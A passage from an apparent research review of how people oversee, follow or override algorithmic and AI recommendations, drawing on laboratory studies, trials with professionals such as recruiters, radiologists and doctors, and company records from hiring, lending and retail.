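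Later experiments by Logg and colleagues support this reading. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly, whose accuracy suffered. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggestion, that people favour algorithms more when deciding for others than for themselves. That fits these experiments less well, since participants on both sides spent much of their time judging strangers.

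Both reactions could therefore occur in one bank. An experienced credit officer who has her own view of the bakery and remembers the loans the score got wrong is in much the same position as Dietvorst's participants. A new officer who has no view of the business and can ask either the software or a colleague is closer to Logg's participants.

### Whether people and AI do better together

People who receive AI advice can make better decisions than they would alone but still do worse than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly a difference in standard deviations,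 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by an effect size of 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same interface for several tasks, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so these findings apply directly to human review.

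Results also varied by type of task. When the task was to choose among fixed options, as loan and hiring decisions usually require, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but this figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments tested older predictive systems. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it, this time by 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes came with a measure of the AI alone, and in these, people working with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the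 two working alone. More capable models have therefore not removed this shortfall, but the margins of error for this figure and the earlier −0.23 overlap, so the update does not show that the shortfall has grown.

Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the update, and because peer review delays publication, the experiments predate the models now in use. In both analyses, the effects varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace.

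The important comparison for human oversight is between people using the AI and the AI alone. If a bank shows that its officers do better with the model than without it, this does not show that the officers improve on the model's own decisions. Even when the right comparison is made, average accuracy is an incomplete test of a reviewer whose main job is to prevent occasional disasters.

### Biased recommendations and narrower choices

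Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied racial bias in shortlisting, which does not look like an error in any single case. They recruited 575 people in the United States, not HR professionals, through an online platform and obtained usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants therefore could not split the three places evenly between the two groups. Each person made four shortlists, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked the same kinds of résumé.

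For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. With moderately biased AI, this share was 75% when the AI favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases and 25% when it favoured them in 26%. The severely biased AI always recommended one group, and participants followed it about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. When the AI always favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these sceptical participants were about 45% less likely to prefer white candidates than without AI.

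The experiment is strong evidence that a human reviewer may pass on bias instead of filtering it out. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because when candidates were equally good, no single choice was wrong, and a participant could reasonably use the AI to break a tie. The harm was in the pattern across cases, and nobody saw enough cases to detect it. The experiment therefore supports checking many decisions together, and gives little reason to expect that reading individual files more carefully would solve the problem.

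Software can also influence a decision by removing options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

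Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. The researchers detected no difference in felt responsibility among the other three groups. Accuracy improved only when one action was left. Participants could still reject that action, but those in all groups rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

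An employer could therefore remove two-thirds of an overseer's options without much changing how responsible she feels. Whether this is good depends on which options are removed. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the right option available, so participants lost only bad ones. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might keep one useless alternative to preserve the feeling of choice, and argue that nobody could then reasonably hold the overseer responsible. Felt responsibility is therefore a poor measure of discretion, as is willingness to use an adjustable forecast. The participants were not trained overseers and no real drone was at risk, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a control room.

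### What a short task leaves out

The hiring game took about 12 minutes, the admissions task 20 and the résumé study 25. The participants had no training in the work, no customer to face and no superior who might reverse their decisions or complain about their speed, so they had almost no professional autonomy to lose. Such experiments can show that a recommendation changes a decision, but not whether skilled staff lose their skills over time or what they learn about a system from months of seeing how its cases turn out.

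It is also unclear in which direction results from lay participants mislead. Lay participants may defer too much because they know too little to object, but Logg's professional forecasters ignored good advice that lay people used. Experiments with professionals, including one with HR and banking staff, are a better guide here.

Laboratory AI also tends to make far more mistakes than an employer would tolerate. The algorithm in the hiring game was wrong in 24% of cases, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If it had been wrong in 1%, more than three-quarters of them would have seen no errors in their 25 cases. Such experiments may well overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of a system that rarely fails. Reviewers' mistaken overrides also do the most damage with such a system.

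The résumé and drone studies also used recommendations fixed in advance, and neither measured how questioning the AI affects people's decisions. An officer who doubts a language model's recommendation can ask about it, and the answer may expose an error or persuade her to give up a justified override.

### Testing remedies

A simple remedy for over-reliance on AI advice is to make rejecting it no harder than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to accept or correct ten carbon emissions figures, which an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Participants who had to do extra work whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bank that demands written reasons only for overrides creates the same imbalance. It could instead ask for a short reason for both overrides and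 acceptances, or for a random sample of both.

Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in the same experiment. The theory that overseers respond to bonuses could still be right, because under that theory the necessary bonus rises steeply as the AI's errors become rarer, and the one tested may have been too small. In one of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, payment had an unexpected effect. Some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 points of the truth, others only for forecasts within 5 points. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the better model.

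Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than financial incentives did. Beck and colleagues surveyed participants about AI a week before the task, and sceptics detected more errors and were more accurate overall. There are two reasons to be cautious about appointing sceptics as overseers on this evidence. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something that goes with scepticism could explain the result. With a very accurate AI, sceptics might also lose more through needless overrides than they gain by catching errors.

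Another common proposal is that staff should record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The 2016 forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues offer indirect support. People who saw the model's forecast first ended up 8.2 points away from it on average, while people who forecast without seeing it were 18.7 points away. Seeing the advice first seems to anchor people to it, which improved accuracy here because the model was better. Deciding first should protect independent judgement, which helps when the reviewer knows something the AI does not but otherwise does harm. This comparison did not test the full procedure, because the people who forecast alone could not revise their answers. Logg's participants did revise, but all of them had guessed first, so they could not be compared with people who saw the advice first.

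Explaining AI recommendations has had mixed results in experiments. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists opacity among the reasons why people reject algorithms that perform well. Explanations may therefore increase acceptance, but an overseer also needs to know when to reject a recommendation. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 update, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments with explanations than in those without. However, these experiments also differed in other ways, and a gain over people alone does not mean that they caught more of the AI's errors. Employers have reason to test explanations on their own cases, including some in which the AI is wrong.

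There is even less evidence on warnings. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. The test, of a kind many employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first shifted choices by up to 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also concerned the participants' own biases, not the AI's, and the researchers did not find that it made people less likely to follow the AI. A general warning that a system makes mistakes could easily backfire, since seeing mistakes led Dietvorst's participants to abandon a model that performed better than they did. A warning that identifies the cases in which the system is unreliable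 would be more useful, but somebody has to know which cases those are.

Changing the recommendations produced the most promising result. In the hiring game, participants knew that every applicant for an engineering job was good. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore built a second algorithm that ignored engineers and gave the best advice for everyone else. Following it blindly could do no better than following the first blindly. But participants who used it made the right decision in 81.6% of cases, more than people or the algorithm could achieve alone. They also overrode it more often than the first algorithm, in 25.6% of cases against 19.7%, so in this experiment a higher override rate went with better decisions.

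Another version also gave no recommendation for some personality types. A perfectly rational person using it would have made one mistake in 25, but participants made about five, probably partly because it was complex. Of the 961 participants who received any kind of recommendation, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who had understood it.

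To design recommendations this way, an organisation needs to know where its staff make mistakes without help. A bank can learn this only from decisions its officers made unaided, and it stops collecting those once every file arrives with a score.

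## Experiments and trials with professionals doing their own work

Researchers can give an AI to a random selection of professionals and compare their decisions with those of professionals working without it. They have done this with recruiters, bank staff and doctors, though often on a simplified version of the job.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

To protect people from discrimination, the EU's AI Act relies partly on the human oversight that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the summer of 2023 to test whether oversight provides this protection. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe the design and results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

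The applicants were 528 members of the public whose performance the researchers already knew. They had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. They had also received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much of it to repay. HR staff then chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bank staff chose whom to lend to. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, and averaged €6.00 in HR and €4.40 in banking.

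The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide without AI, 477 to see grades from a "generic" AI, and 474 to see grades from a "fair" AI. The generic AI used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while the fair AI ignored gender and nationality. Both AIs were conventional statistical models, not language models. Participants who saw grades knew which AI they were using, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

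Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The Commission's news summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), mentions only that they followed the two equally, which a reader could easily take to mean that they followed both closely.

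The professionals earned less by ignoring the AI. According to the team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), bank staff with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 109.8 points on average, while the borrowers it recommended repaid 119.8. Bank staff without AI chose borrowers who repaid 109.1, no better than picking at random. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, because the models were trained on data from the same 528 people they were used to assess. The professionals also had little chance to add anything, since they saw no information about applicants that the generic AI had not used. In later interviews, participants said their strength lay in judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, but the experiment gave them no information about either.

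Despite the low adherence, the AI changed who was chosen. Without it, participants preferred women to otherwise identical men, and German participants preferred Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, especially Italian participants, who had shown no such bias on their own. The team's two publications differ on how the generic AI affected the preference for women. According to the paper, it turned into discrimination against them, but according to the full report, it shrank overall and reversed only among male participants. Both describe a shift towards men, but it is less certain that women ended up at a disadvantage overall.

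A recommendation that people rarely follow can still have this effect because it pushes in the same direction every time. The 477 participants with the generic AI made over 5,700 choices. Their personal reasons for overriding it varied and partly cancelled out, but the AI's preference for Germans did not. Participants' own preferences also mattered as much with AI as without it, so the AI's bias added to theirs. A low adherence rate therefore does not show that staff are filtering out discrimination.

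The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, nine Italians and four Germans. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on how decisions had turned out. The finding about company interests comes only from these 13 interviews, not from all 1,411 participants, though it is often quoted as a result of the whole study. If it is typical, giving such staff more freedom to override an AI would do little about a bias that suits their employer.

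Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed it, so surveys that ask people whether they rely on AI may not show whether they follow it.

### Recruiters with stronger and weaker AI

Gaudeul and colleagues varied the AI's fairness, while Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied its accuracy to test the economic models' prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is better.

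Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so the right answers were known. One group had no AI and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters knew these figures. They reviewed four of the first 12 applications alone and eight with their assigned AI, learning after each one whether they had been right. Only the last 32, which they reviewed without feedback, counted towards the results. The analysis leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

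| AI accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click on significantly more information, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same material. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI therefore made people work harder, and there is no clear sign that the better one made them lazier than they would have been unaided.

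The difference in accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua's main evidence is a ten-point score that also takes into account recruiters' confidence. Those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The paper's well-known conclusion that a worse AI can make a better partner is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

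Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a more precise AI leaves recruiters with less doubt, so they accept more of its recommendations without checking, including some wrong ones. In the formal model, where checking always reveals the truth, an imperfect AI leads to worse decisions than a useless one.

If the 85% AI had decided alone, it would have been right about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used either of the imperfect systems, so these findings don't mean that an employer should buy the weaker AI. A weaker AI may have an advantage only if the employer has to keep a person in charge of each decision, for legal reasons or because staff have information that the AI lacks.

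The paper's adherence rates also need careful reading. It reports that recruiters followed the AI with 85% accuracy in about 74% of cases and the one with 75% accuracy in about 53%. Recruiters using the less accurate AI were right 75.4% of the time. To do that while following it in only 53% of cases, they would have had to correct about 95% of its errors while reversing 31% of its sound recommendations. This is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the 53% may not measure how often they followed the AI.

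### Reading chest X-rays with AI

Radiologists often have information that the AI lacks, such as whether the patient has a cough. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this information is and whether radiologists combine it well with AI predictions. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023 and used an image classifier from 2019.

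In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave a probability for each possible finding, and radiologists reported their own probability and whether they would follow the finding up. One group assessed the same patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's predictions. The researchers compared every answer with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. This is a reasonable standard because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test, but it measures agreement with experts, not whether the patient was ill.

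The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards those predictions. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident perform worse.

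Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Their model uses log-odds, so independent pieces of evidence add up. A radiologist's final log-odds are *d* times her own log-odds plus *b* times the evidence from the AI. Someone who reasons perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to her own information. The radiologists' *b* was smaller than their *d*, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the data and also finds that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

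The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI as an independent second opinion. For example, a shadow on the X-ray might raise a radiologist's estimate of the odds of disease from 1:1 to 3:1. If the AI's estimate is also 3:1 and is based only on that shadow, the odds should stay at 3:1, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies them to 9:1. Double counting can make the AI's advice harmful. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the advice too little weight cannot do so by itself, since moving part of the way towards good information is still an improvement.

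They then worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction, the consequences of wrong decisions and the cost of a radiologist's time. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the AI would decide the cases it could predict with high confidence, and radiologists would decide the rest with its help. Given how radiologists actually reason, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Agarwal, Moehring and the economist Alexander Wolitzky, develops a more general way to divide cases that uses measured results and needs no full model of how people reason.

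Such a division would give radiologists complete control over method and conclusion in some cases and none in others. They would also lose control over attention, since the AI's prediction would determine which patients they saw. The result depends on radiologists continuing to make the same two mistakes. The calculations by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that many more patients should go to a radiologist with AI if training could correct those mistakes.

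### Doctors given wrong advice

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, which might help a doctor spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors handle such mistakes, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

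Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases without them, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with the flawed advice and 90.5% with the unaltered advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the AI, although nobody had to. The training and the freedom to ignore the advice did not prevent the errors from harming the doctors' performance.

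The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. A related trial suggests how much they might have gained from good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Every doctor in both trials had received training, so neither trial shows its effect.

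Errors can do even more damage if doctors have already come to trust the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

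Warnings about particular cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 trained doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is a promising way to identify unreliable recommendations. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may be worse at detecting genuine mistakes, particularly ones they would have made themselves.

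### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest medical evidence in favour of AI comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in a real screening programme, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, AI software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two.

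Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, the medical news service ecancer reported in January 2026.

In this trial, the AI not only advised radiologists but also determined how much attention each mammogram received. A radiologist still read every image and decided whether to call the woman back. Because the trial tested the AI's sorting and marking of mammograms together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit. It also did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

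### Why AI helps in some trials and not in others

Professionals have more to gain when the AI is much better than they are, but they may not achieve that gain. The table compares how much they improved with how much they could have improved by always following the AI.

| Professionals and measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff with generic AI, points repaid (Gaudeul and colleagues) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 7% |
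| HR staff with generic AI, sums completed (Gaudeul and colleagues) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 14% |
| Recruiters with 85% AI, correct decisions (Dell’Acqua) | 72.3% | 74.4% | 85% | 17% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, reasoning score (*The impact of large language models*) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |

The gains in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The doctors in Pakistan improved far more, perhaps because a language model supplies arguments that a doctor can check and adopt, while the other systems supplied only a grade or a verdict. The scoring may also have helped, because doctors earned credit for listing evidence for and against a diagnosis and for proposing next steps, which language models do readily. But this cannot be the whole explanation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors with similar scoring,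 in which access to a language model raised the median score only from 74% to 76%, although the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. Those doctors started from a much higher level than the doctors in Pakistan, and the trials also differed in setting and cases.

How work is divided between the AI and staff seems to matter at least as much as the AI's accuracy. The AI used by the Swedish radiologists directed a second reader to the riskiest mammograms, so it was useful before they had to decide how far to trust a prediction. The radiologists in the American experiment had to weigh a probability against their own opinion in every case, and this is where they made mistakes. An organisation may therefore gain more from using AI to decide which cases need a second person than from showing everybody a recommendation.

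Experience has mixed effects. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the 75%-accurate AI improved more experienced recruiters' results by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced ones. The near-perfect AI helped the more experienced recruiters less (10.9 points against 16.8). In Dratsch's study, experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than novices did. Both results could arise because experienced staff rely less on advice. If so, they, like sceptics, may not be the best overseers of a system that is nearly always right.

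Financial incentives explain less of the performance in these studies than one might expect. The recruiters and the Commission's participants were paid for good results and still did worse than the better AI systems would have done alone. In the X-ray study, Vietnamese hospital radiologists received no payment yet performed about as well as the paid radiologists, although payment was not randomly assigned between the two groups. The sums in all of the studies were also small compared with what is at stake in a real job, where a recruiter may worry more about defending an override to a manager than about losing a $20 bonus.

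### What changes over years of use

Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour and the doctors in Pakistan for 75 minutes, and even the longest version of the X-ray study had only four sessions. Like the laboratory experiments, the trials with wrong advice contained far more errors than a working system should make, so they provide little evidence of how alert a doctor will be when the AI has been right 500 times in a row.

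Records from routine use suggest that professionals' reliance on AI changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large hospital system who checked scans for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year but about 16% over the whole study, so the rate presumably fell later. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully. A short trial would have missed this later change.

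The Swedish trial followed patients for long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. However, its results measure how well radiologists and AI perform together, so they would not show whether the radiologists had become worse at reading mammograms alone. Hospital records on endoscopy give some reason to think this could happen. A hospital could check by withholding the AI from a small random share of cases every year, but those patients would receive what the hospital believes to be worse care.

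## Company records of staff accepting or overriding recommendations

Companies that give staff algorithmic recommendations often log what the system proposed, what the employee decided and what happened next. These logs cover months or years of ordinary work. Most of the studies below come from retail and hiring, and most of the systems are forecasting or scoring models from before 2025, not language models.

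### Why a log rarely settles who was right

Company records show the outcome only of the option that staff chose. Suppose a bank's officers approve some loans that the credit model recommended refusing, and 8% of these borrowers default, compared with 3% of the borrowers the model recommended. The overrides were still profitable if the bank makes money on any group of loans with a default rate below 10%, because the alternative to each override was to refuse the loan, not to lend to a safer customer. The officers may also have chosen well among the applicants the model rejected, but the bank cannot check this because it has no repayment records for those it refused.

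Staff also tend to override recommendations in unusual cases. For example, a shop manager might order extra bread for a street festival, when any forecast is likely to be poor. Comparing that day with ordinary days measures the effect of the festival as much as the manager's judgement.

To try to overcome these difficulties, researchers have compared managers who face similar cases, looked for cases in which both options eventually produced an outcome, or randomly decided whether an override took effect. Random assignment gives the clearest evidence, but the company must be willing to ignore some of its staff's decisions.

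### Hiring against a test score

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm based on the performance of earlier workers then rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. The first version of the study covered more than 300,000 hires, according to a 2015 report by the trade news site Carrier Management. The revised version covers about 266,000, including 91,000 that 445 managers made after the firms introduced the test.

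Early departures were expensive because firms paid for training that often took several weeks, and the median worker stayed only 99 days. Once a location introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each better-rated applicant a manager passed over when hiring someone. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible, given the applicants and the vacancies. For example, a manager might hire one green and one yellow applicant from a pool of three greens and two yellows, where green is the better rating. The manager passed over two greens to hire the yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is a third, even though half the hires were yellow. The average rate of 22% is therefore not the share of hires that went against the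 test.

Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. The test also increased how long workers stayed by less at locations with more exceptions. The increase was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test missed, hires should have been better where exceptions were more common. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often biased or mistaken.

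They also found cases that come close to showing how long passed-over applicants would have stayed. Sometimes a manager passed over a green applicant, hired a yellow one, and then hired the green applicant in a later month. These greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds was stronger, since the greens and yellows passed over for them stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the reds. Managers might have accepted shorter service in return for better work, but data on output per hour from six of the firms showed no sign of this.

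The study's main weakness is that the researchers could see hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the data show an exception even though the manager did not choose to override the test. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this is less likely. The study is good evidence that many of these managers overrode the test too often, but it does not show that they should never have done so. The managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' judgement to be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

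### Experiments that ignored some overrides

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a more direct test, which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha designed with the agreement of a US car-parts retailer. An algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to identify parts that were not worth their shelf space. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The researchers could therefore compare the results of the buyers' decisions with those of the algorithm's.

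The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, but for products new to the market the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), the researchers' summary of the experiment, also reports that buyers did better than the algorithm on growing products and worse on mature and declining ones. The algorithm has no sales history for a new part, but buyers can ask manufacturers, who know about early demand because they supply the dealers that do warranty repairs. Most parts in the stores were older, so the overrides lowered profitability overall. A company that looked only at the overall result would have abolished the overrides on new parts too.

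*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices by default, but category managers can override it with a larger discount. They did so for about 7% of daily prices. In each experiment, the company blocked the managers' changes for a random selection of product groups. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It included only the half of overrides with the worse forecast effect on profit margins. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and included overrides regardless of their forecast effect.

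| Effect of blocking overrides on the products concerned | Overrides with the worst forecasts | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% is probably so large because some of these products would otherwise have sold at a loss, making the baseline profit small. In the second experiment, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled each other out. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seems to have increased it, though that increase could be due to chance. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm could not track, but unlike the algorithm, they set the same discount in every country. Two weeks may be too short to show the full cost of clothes that stay unsold at a higher price.

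A lending experiment produced a more favourable result for staff. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the task required and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four versions, evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gain was larger when evaluators treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. The bank staff in the European Commission's experiment, by contrast, had no information of their own to add.

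### Private information and misplaced confidence

The best reason for staff to override a system is that they have information it lacks. The car-parts buyers had such information about new products, and *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers improved on a forecasting model by overriding it selectively when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain.

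Staff sometimes override recommendations outside these situations. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* examined how store managers responded to a system that recommended when to order stock and how much. Managers delayed orders that the system recommended, placed others that it did not, and tended to increase the quantities. They followed the system more closely when its forecasts were less precise, the reverse of what the company needed. Managers probably trusted themselves with easy decisions and relied on the system when demand was hard to predict. A rise in adherence during difficult periods could therefore mean that staff are giving up their own judgement when it is most valuable.

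Understanding how a system works can also make people too confident about correcting it. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) describes a field experiment at Tapestry, the owner of the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Staff decided how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they saw recommendations from a simple weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a hard-to-understand machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

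Staff accepted the simple model's recommendations less often. When one surprised them, they came up with a story about how the model had reached it and overruled it on that basis. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

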